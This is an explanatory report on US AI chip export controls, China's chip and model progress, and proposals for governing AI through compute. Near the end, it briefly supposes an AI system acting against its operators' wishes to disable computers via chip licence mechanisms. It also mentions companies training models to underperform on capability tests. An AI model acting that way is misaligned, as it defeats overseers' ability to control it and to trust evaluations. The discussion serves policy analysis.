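The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides who gets a licence.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The bureau requires licences to send China the most powerful AI chips or the machines that make advanced chips |
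| October 2023 | It tightens the limits to catch chips that Nvidia had designed for China, and covers Chinese-owned firms abroad |
| December 2024 | It adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking machines |
| January 2025 | It publishes the "diffusion framework", a licensing system for the whole world |
| April 2025 | It requires licences for the H20, by then Nvidia's main chip for China |
| May 2025 | It announces that it will not enforce the diffusion framework |
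| July 2025 | Washington lets H20 sales resume, and China then restricts imports |
| January 2026 | The bureau starts to consider licences for the more powerful H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | It restricts remote use of chips by Chinese companies and rescinds most of the diffusion framework |

The controls also depend on allied governments, because some chipmaking machines come only from companies in their countries. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of some older machines.

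Nvidia kept designing chips to fit under the limits. After 2022 it sold China versions of its best chips with slower connections between them. When the 2023 rules caught those, it offered the H20, which had much less processing power. The 2023 rules use a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

A chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying by their length makes different chips comparable.

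| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Bits per number | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 8 | 2,368 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 1,000 | 8 | 8,000 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |
| Nvidia B300 | 13,500 | 4 | 54,000 |

The main limit in the 2023 export controls was a total processing performance of 4,800. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips had reached a factor of 23.6, and that the change of policy on the H200 could shrink it to 3.54. The first factor is about 6.7 times the second, which is roughly the ratio of an H200's processing performance to an H20's.

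A fixed limit on chip exports gets stricter as chips improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips on 16-bit numbers has doubled every 1.43 years. If that pace continued and the limit stayed at the level of the H200, a 3.54-fold gap would grow to about 15-fold in three years.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets conditions for exporting the H200 to China. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait longer for their own chips, and an independent American laboratory must test each shipment. Total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received. If American customers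 had received a million H200s, China could get up to 500,000, with a combined compute of more than half of Huawei's output for 2026. Chinese-owned firms outside China still face a presumption of denial, meaning that the bureau will normally refuse a license.

The diffusion framework would have sorted countries into tiers and required licences for the weights of some AI models as well as for chips. The bureau abandoned it days before 15 May 2025, the deadline for exporters to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The older requirement for licences to supply Chinese-owned firms abroad survived, and the bureau reminded exporters of it in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

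Another rule extended the blacklist kept by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to subsidiaries of the listed companies. BIS (2025) suspended the rule until 9 November 2026 and may extend the suspension.

The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It is meant to stop companies from getting around the controls by using data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is only about 760 H100s. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Exporters also need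 licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American.

Suppliers reacted before the deadline. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites a Korean report that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. It adds that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips.

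### How many chips China has obtained

In 2024 legal sales were still China's main source of chips. About one million Nvidia chips reached China legally that year, while Huawei made about 200,000, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Most of the Nvidia chips were weakened versions. Nvidia sold China almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the April 2025 restriction, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that their combined processing power equals that of only about 220,000 H100s. This figure somewhat understates the H20s' value for answering users' requests, because that work depends heavily on memory speed and the H20 has faster memory than the H100.

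Legal sales then nearly stopped, only partly because of the American rules. In the spring of 2026 Nvidia still had been unable to ship H20s or H200s to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles*, which suggests that China may have been slow to approve imports partly to help its own suppliers. The prediction that China would buy heavily when the rules loosened has therefore failed so far, though apparently because of Beijing's policy and not because Chinese firms lost interest. Buyers of smuggled hardware have paid perhaps one and a half to two times the original price.

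Estimates of chip smuggling into China vary widely. Epoch AI's central estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled by the end of 2025, almost 50% more than ChinaTalk's estimate. Epoch's range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, largely because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Nanos and colleagues, whose firm SemiAnalysis sells data on the chip supply chain, estimate that enough restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China to need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. At 2 kilowatts per chip, that would be about 750,000 chips, many of them probably more powerful than an H100.

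Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute but only 3 per cent of the world's. Evading the controls therefore added a lot to China's compute, though the amount was fairly small compared with what American companies had.

Huawei's AI chip production quadrupled to about 800,000 in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to nearly double this year. The Council on Foreign Relations article *China's AI Chip Deficit* had called 800,000 a "very aggressive" assumption, twice the highest public estimate, so Huawei did better than most outsiders expected. The article still predicted that Huawei would produce only about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and Epoch AI's latest estimate of that share is slightly lower.

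### What Huawei and SMIC can make

SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to work without extreme ultraviolet machines, so it prints the finest patterns in several passes with older ones. This takes longer, costs more and creates more chances for error. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. That is about half the density of the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this advantage until at least 2030.

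Huawei has changed its designs to suit SMIC. Each Ascend 910C, its main AI chip of 2025, contains two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres, and many of those pieces reportedly came from TSMC. The Ascend 950 relies much more on SMIC and uses two pieces of about 400 square millimetres. Smaller pieces are less likely to contain a defect. A standard approximation is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area. If D were 0.2, for example, 26 per cent of the larger pieces would be free of defects, compared with 45 per cent of the smaller ones. Real yields can be higher because manufacturers can often switch off the faulty part of a chip.

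The Ascend 950 has about half the processing power of the H100 of 2022, so Huawei is roughly four years behind. At the rate of progress Del Sozzo and colleagues report, four years amounts to a factor of seven, which is close to the actual gap between the Ascend 950 and Nvidia's B300. Huawei compares better when price is taken into account. If the version with the faster memory costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, then per dollar it offers less than a third of the B300's processing power but the same memory bandwidth.

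Huawei has coped with its shortage of memory by using several sources, as Epoch AI's breakdown of its likely output for 2026 shows:

| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, cheaper memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | High-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled from abroad |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | High-bandwidth memory, Chinese |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | High-bandwidth memory, smuggled |

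About a third of these chips depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's stockpile of it to run out this year. Processors are a less pressing problem. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, while 20,000 would be enough to make millions of Ascend processors a month. The restriction on memory attracted less attention than the ones on AI chips, but it may therefore be holding Huawei back more now. It would probably have worked sooner if Huawei had not stockpiled memory before the rule took effect.

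*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip by nine months and admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. An earlier design will help only if Huawei can get memory for it. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026, but by then the weakness of Huawei's processors will matter more.

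### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese AI models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese chips are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model reached an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and the release of the open model's weights. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. The gap was 95 days for Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025.

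These lags make the gap look smaller than it is because they describe leading models on their release day. By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and American firms may have had equally good models privately for some time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the typical lag between open and closed models at about four months.

Gaps on difficult tasks can also be larger than a general index shows. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes tests in which British and American government testers compared Kimi K3 with leading American models at hacking. On 41 known weaknesses in a web browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so on about 20. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for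 the strongest American models. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so the results reflect the models' capabilities rather than what ordinary users can get them to do.

Chinese developers are only a few months behind American ones, which is surprising because China has only about a tenth of the world's compute. Developers who come later can use better methods and so need less compute, but this explains little of the result. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every eight months, a developer three months behind would need only about 23 per cent less. Chinese developers can also train their models on American models' answers, a practice called distillation, and they rent chips abroad. American companies use much of their compute to serve customers, so their advantage in training any one model is smaller than their advantage in chips.

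The lag may be due as much to business strategy as to chips. On 3 December the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, nearly twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though the export controls do not limit Amazon's supply of chips. American companies usually keep their best models closed, while Chinese companies have more reason to release theirs openly.

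### Slower growth and a stronger rival

The controls have very probably reduced China's stock of compute. Nvidia said in late 2023 that China and a few other restricted countries had accounted for 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. If Chinese firms had bought 20 per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output, they would have received the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, over five times as much compute as Huawei will make. China would therefore have had far more compute this year without the controls, even if Huawei had produced nothing. This rough estimate assumes that Beijing would have allowed the imports. Rhodium Group notes that Chinese developers say compute is a main constraint on their work.

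Because Nvidia's output is limited, selling fewer chips to China also leaves more for American buyers. The extra supply helps the United States stay ahead even if it does nothing to stop China from catching up later.

The main argument against the controls is that they help Chinese chipmakers in the long run. Chinese buyers who cannot get Nvidia's chips have to try Huawei's, and their orders pay for new factories and better software. Manufacturers learn mostly from their own production, as they did in the memory-chip contest with Japan. Chinese firms made 41 per cent of the AI server chips shipped in China in 2025, according to WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, June 2026) reported that the two firms were set to dominate the market. Huawei expects $12 billion of revenue from AI chips this year (Tom's Hardware,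 *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*).

The chip shortage probably also led Chinese developers to use their chips more efficiently. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had weakened for China, and wrote software to cope with their slow connections. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that the shortage probably encouraged many of the innovations that Chinese firms have since published. But American developers can use published methods too, and they have more chips, so greater efficiency does not necessarily close the gap.

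Rhodium Group adds that the controls encouraged China to concentrate on spreading cheap open-weight models through its industries. If Jeffrey Ding is right that diffusion matters more than invention, the controls may have pushed China towards the better strategy. But running those models for hundreds of millions of people takes a lot of compute, so the shortage also limits diffusion.

### Why no clean comparison exists

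The effects of the controls are hard to isolate because there is no similar country without controls to compare China with. Comparing China before and after the October 2022 rules is not much help either. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the rules, so demand for AI chips would have soared anyway. China had already been subsidising its chip industry for years, and the United States had restricted Huawei in 2019 and 2020. Both governments have since changed their policies repeatedly, and companies have stockpiled chips and memory in anticipation of these changes.

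China's own restrictions make it especially hard to say what caused the shift to Chinese chips. A Chinese company may buy from Huawei in 2026 because Washington will not let Nvidia sell its best chips to China, because Beijing discourages imports, or because Huawei's chip is good enough, and sales figures don't distinguish between these reasons.

Some indicators would be more informative:

| Indicator | If the controls mainly hold China back | If they mainly strengthen a rival |
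|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output once its foreign memory runs out | Stalls or falls | Keeps growing |
| Chips that Chinese firms choose for training their best models | Still mostly Nvidia's | Increasingly Chinese |
| Price of smuggled Nvidia chips | Stays far above the normal price | Falls towards it |
| Lag of Chinese models after the new limits on remote access | Lengthens during 2027 | Stays at a few months |

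The evidence on training so far suggests that the controls are working. WireScreen counts 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025, and only two of them were trained on Chinese-made chips. Chinese firms may be starting to train more models on domestic chips, but this will be weaker evidence against the controls if Beijing orders the switch.

Limits on remote access may offer the best test of the controls, because Chinese firms get over a third of their compute from chips abroad. If they lose most of that overseas compute and their lag behind American firms stays the same, compute matters less at the frontier than the policymakers behind the controls assume. If the lag grows, that would be strong evidence that the controls work, unless American progress happened to speed up at the same time.

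### CoCom and encryption

The United States has tried to withhold technology before. From about 1950 until 1994, it and its allies ran the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), whose members agreed not to sell listed goods to the Soviet bloc without permission. The Soviet Union never caught up in computing. In the late 1960s it decided to copy IBM's System/360 mainframes, but by the time its factories were making the copies, IBM had moved on to the next generation.

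CoCom's success is hard to judge for the same reason as the chip controls' success. Soviet industry was bad at adopting even its own inventions, so it might have lagged behind even with full access to Western computers. Some restricted equipment also reached the Soviet Union. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied equipment that helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers.

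China is a harder target than the Soviet Union was. It has a huge electronics industry, a large home market and many engineers who have worked for foreign chip companies. It was also a major customer for American chips, so refusing to sell to it costs much more. But the allies have fewer companies to watch, because only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet machines, whereas many Western firms could make good machine tools in the Soviet era.

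Controls on encryption failed much more clearly. For most of the 1990s the United States restricted exports of software with strong encryption, and American firms often sold foreigners a version with 40-bit keys. Such a key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1997 a student at Berkeley broke one in three and a half hours. Anyone abroad could already get strong encryption from the internet. Phil Zimmermann's program PGP spread overseas soon after its release in 1991. His supporters later printed its code in books, which they could export legally, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into computers. The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000.

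Having a smuggled H100 does not let a company make another, whereas a person with one copy of the encryption program PGP could make a million more for almost nothing. Even with Nvidia's complete designs, SMIC would lack the machines and process knowledge to manufacture Nvidia's latest chips. Smuggled chips also age quickly, so a country that relies on them has to keep smuggling.

AI models are more like encryption software. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to get licences before offering its two most advanced models to foreigners, including those living in the United States. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. It could do that because the models ran on computers it controlled. Moonshot cannot do the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, because the model's weights are already public.

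## Compute as a lever for governing AI

Leading in a technology is different from being able to deny it to others or set conditions on how they use it. The Dutch government can stop other countries from buying ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines, although no Dutch company trains a leading AI model. The Chinese company Moonshot makes one of the best open-weight models but can't stop anyone from running it.

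### Hubs, chokepoints and telegraph cables

In *Weaponised interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how ordinary commerce gives some governments the power to deny others access. Companies save money by sending their business through the best-connected hub, and newcomers join it because everyone else already has. A few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic, although nobody designed them as tools of state power. A government with authority over a hub can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect").

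The government also needs laws and agencies that let it act. Nearly all large banks send payment instructions through SWIFT, a cooperative with headquarters near Brussels, so the United States and its European allies could monitor and block bank transfers as long as they agreed. American agencies could collect a great deal of information from the internet, but in 2019 they had no legal means of cutting other countries off from it. Controlling the AI chip supply chain requires agreement, as with SWIFT, because the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands each have authority over a different indispensable company.

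British firms built most of the early telegraph network. *Digital Chokepoints* (Porcellacchia, Trebesch and Wache, 2026) estimates that 65 per cent of telegraph messages in 1900 travelled over British-controlled cables. In 1914 Britain cut most of Germany's direct overseas cables, which forced Germany to send telegrams over lines that its enemies could tap. British intelligence intercepted a telegram that offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. Its publication in 1917 reportedly hastened the American decision to enter the war.

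Britain had this power because it had built the cables first, but using it encouraged other countries to build their own. In 1898 the United States cut Spain's links to Cuba, and in 1899 Britain restricted cable traffic during the Boer War. France, Germany and the United States then expanded their networks, often on routes that Britain dominated. A state-backed German company opened a direct line to New York in 1900. The line did not help Germany in 1914, because the British could reach the new cables too. Germany also tried to develop wireless, which had no cable to cut.

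A large market share does not always bring much coercive power. Porcellacchia and colleagues estimate that about 70 per cent of international data now crosses at least one American-owned cable. But when they simulate an American embargo, the worst losses are in Central and South America, where there are few other cables. American leverage through chips likewise depends on a country's alternatives to Nvidia's products as well as on how many Nvidia sells.

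### Why hardware is easier to control than software

The main case for compute governance comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Several of the authors worked at OpenAI, and they disagreed about which of the policies they described would be desirable. They rate the inputs to AI, and the trained models that result, on four properties:

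| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to detect | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Easy to withhold | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Easy to measure | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling, so it is hard to hide. Whoever has the chips can disconnect other users, and two people cannot use the same processing power at once, whereas a published algorithm can spread without limit. Inspectors can count chips and look up how fast they are. A few companies make nearly all the advanced chips.

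Detection is probably the weakest of the four. Regulators can find a data centre by satellite but can't see what its computers are doing, and most large data centres do a lot of work unrelated to AI. Regulators therefore need help from the owners.

Sastry and colleagues want governments to regulate training as well as use, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, while running a finished copy may take only a few dozen. Once copies have spread widely, governments can no longer find them all.

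### Reporting thresholds

Governments have mostly used compute to decide which models deserve scrutiny. The number of operations in a training run is

operations = chips × operations per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents, though it can argue that its model does not pose such a risk. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act as passed lets the Commission fine developers from August 2026. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that the Commission can also revise the threshold without the full approval of Parliament.

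President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. His administration also abandoned the diffusion framework, which, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, would have covered the weights of closed models above the same threshold.

The next table shows how long a training run would take to reach each limit, including two that researchers have proposed for an international agreement. It assumes that an H100 achieves 40 per cent of its top speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and that all of Colossus 2, with about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, could work on one model.

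| Operations | Use as a limit | 1,000 H100s | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Proposed treaty: approval needed | 7 hours | 22 seconds |
| 10²⁴ | Proposed treaty: ban | 29 days | 36 minutes |
| 10²⁵ | EU: presumed systemic risk | 290 days | 6 hours |
| 10²⁶ | Former American rules | 8 years | 2.5 days |

The EU threshold is therefore easy for the largest companies to cross but still hard for small ones, which it spares from regulation. However, it doesn't separate an ordinary commercial model from the most powerful one in the world. It also depends on developers to count their compute honestly, unless someone else can check.

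### Checks on cloud customers

Cloud companies could do some of that checking, since many developers rent chips from them. Sastry and colleagues suggest "know your customer" rules like those for banks, under which a cloud company would verify its customers' identities and report very large jobs. Outside China, three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, own most of the data centres that could train a large model, so relatively few firms would have to cooperate. A customer could still divide a job among several providers, and only a regulator that received reports from all of them would notice.

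Under the American limits on remote access that took effect in November 2026, data-centre operators also have to know which of their customers are Chinese. One site can offer a Chinese company roughly 760 H100s without a licence. A company that rented all of them would need just over a year to reach 10²⁵ operations.

Such reports would also reveal which companies are planning large projects. Sastry and colleagues warn that leaks could help competitors and hostile governments, and that monitoring could threaten people's privacy. They therefore recommend leaving small-scale computing alone.

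### Chip location and licence conditions

A chip's location can show whether a buyer has smuggled it elsewhere. A trusted server sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, using a secret key inside it, and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so

distance ≤ speed of light × reply time / 2

A server can estimate how far away a chip is by timing the chip's reply to a message. If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A chip sold to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur but moved to Shanghai could not reply that quickly to a server in Kuala Lumpur. Members of the US Congress introduced a bill in May 2025 to require location checks on exported chips. The designer would have to build the feature in, and the owner would have to keep the chip connected. Older chips might not support it, and the check does not show what a chip is doing.

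Sastry and colleagues describe a stronger version, in which a chip slows down or stops unless a regulator regularly renews its digital licence. They would consider this only if the expected harm from AI were extremely high. Hackers, or an AI system acting against its operators' wishes, might use the mechanism to disable a country's computers.

An export licence can set conditions on a sale without changing the chip. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. The seller, the buyer and usually the buyer's government all have to cooperate. Washington has the most bargaining power before delivery, but it keeps some afterwards because a buyer that breaks the rules may not get the next generation of chips.

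### Verifying an international agreement

The most far-reaching proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It comes from staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI much smarter than people would probably kill everyone if built with anything like current methods. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

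At the speed assumed in the table, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the level the treaty bans, so small groups would have little room to cheat. Enforcing the ban would be much harder, because governments would have to find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Inspectors would at first need constant physical access to the large sites.

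For a treaty to limit AI development, the United States and China would have to agree first, then bring in or pressure every other country that could train a large model. Chip makers would have to account for each new chip. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped development alone, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty and that the United States would give up its lead by joining one.

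### What hosting data centres adds

A country that builds data centres gains some control over AI even if foreigners own them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that the host can tax them, inspect them, require local partners and insist that certain data stay in the country. A foreign company that has spent billions on a site also has more reason to negotiate than one that serves the country from abroad. But the host still depends on others for new chips and model updates.

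Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare hosts to the oil exporters in OPEC, and suggest that a bloc with even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI infrastructure could do real damage by taking it offline. The comparison seems to overstate hosts' leverage, because an idle chip becomes obsolete, while oil left in the ground can be sold later. A host that switched off a foreign company's data centre would probably hurt the company's customers once, and then nobody would want to build there again.

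The United States has the strongest position because it hosts most of the compute and its companies design most of the chips. Its power over other countries will shrink as they learn to make their own chips. If Chinese firms could supply China and also export large numbers of good chips, a third country that disliked American conditions could buy from them instead. Huawei is still far from this because it can't make enough chips for China. A rival's ability to build chip factories therefore matters much more to the supplier's leverage than its ability to build power stations.

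### The Gulf states and an allied coalition

The Gulf states have money and energy but depend on American chips. Their governments can order state-owned utilities to give data centres priority, which helps explain why the Emirates build so quickly. They also have possible partners besides the United States. France and the Emirates, for example, are planning a joint venture worth over $30 billion.

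Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the United States should work with the Gulf states but not rely on them too heavily. They cite the states' close ties to China and interest in using AI for surveillance, as well as war. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. One estimate put the price of war insurance in the Gulf at $5 million for $100 million of cover, 19 times the earlier price. Like Germany's cables, data centres are useful only to the extent that their owners can protect them. The Gulf countries together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, less than a fifth of the American total.

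They propose a loose coalition of democracies instead. Canada has hydropower, northern Europe has wind and a cool climate, and Australia has sun. If India joined, the members would generate far more electricity than China. They would speed up permits for one another's projects, invest together in industries where China controls supplies, such as mineral processing, and share rules for reporting AI accidents. The Trump administration's Pax Silica initiative already aims to secure parts of the supply chain with partner countries, although it may concentrate on the Gulf for data centres.

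The allies would have to trust Washington. That became harder in June 2026, when a sudden American order cut off two Anthropic models and allied governments learned how quickly they could lose access. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the government published no criteria for the order and at first made no exception for allies. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. General access to one of the models returned on 1 July.

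The coalition and the treaty also have conflicting aims. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to use compute to stay ahead of China, partly because a comfortable lead would let them take more care over safety. Scher and colleagues want both sides to stop, which requires China's consent. China might be less willing to admit inspectors if it thought the wider purpose was to keep it behind.

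### How long the leverage can last

Developers need less compute every year to reach a given level of ability. If the requirement halved every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today could be matched in about 27 months with 10²⁴, which 1,000 H100s could perform in a month. Sastry and colleagues answer that the best models will still need the most compute, so regulators can keep watching the few companies at the frontier and prepare for what smaller ones will be able to do later. This works well for early warning, but it does not help if some level of ability is too dangerous for anyone to have, which is why Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better algorithms.

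Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, suggest lowering the threshold whenever a model matches earlier results with less compute. That would keep the threshold meaningful, but each reduction would bring more ordinary companies and universities under the rules.

Models can also give better answers by computing for longer when someone uses them, for example by trying many solutions and choosing the best. A threshold on training compute does not count this extra computation. Cloud companies could count all the compute that a customer uses and would then notice somebody running thousands of copies of a model, but they would be much less likely to notice one dangerous project on a few dozen chips.

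Open-weight models make small projects like that easier. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1,400 gigabytes at four bits each, so 18 H100s could hold it. Limits on compute can still restrict how many copies someone runs, and rules on training can apply before a developer releases the weights, but no one can recall the weights after that. This permanence is an advantage for countries without frontier developers. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that these countries keep open-weight models as partial insurance against being cut off, run important systems on their own hardware and negotiate guarantees of access. They add that China could stop its companies from releasing new models openly.

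Controls also give other countries a reason to build their own supply. Roughly, it is worth doing so if

chance of being cut off × loss if it happens > extra cost of own supply

If losing access would cost a country $50 billion and building its own supply would cost an extra $5 billion, it should build once it thinks the chance of being cut off is above 10 per cent. A supplier that threatens to cut off access can therefore weaken its own position even if it never does so. The United States kept the ability to deny access to its GPS satellite navigation service in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on alternatives.

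The best reply is that chips are harder to duplicate than cables or satellites. Germany had a cable to New York within about a year of deciding to build its own network, whereas ASML needed two decades to make its most advanced machines work in a factory. Chinese manufacturers have gained customers because of the chip restrictions but are still well behind. A supplier can make its advantage last longer by using it rarely and under clear rules, because its customers then have less reason to plan for being cut off.

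### Limiting ability instead of compute

Governments could limit compute or limit what a model is able to do. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer a compute limit as the main trigger for a pause, because it applies before dangerous abilities appear, while tests for those abilities can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. They would use tests only to decide when to lower the limit.

Testing a model's abilities could identify one that a better algorithm had made dangerous with little compute, which counting operations would miss. But companies could train their models to do badly on the tests, and outsiders can verify compute more easily than ability. An inspector can count chips from delivery records, but only the company, or an evaluator it lets in, can test an unreleased model. A company that refused to take part would still need chips, so a government would probably have to control compute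 as well to enforce the limits.
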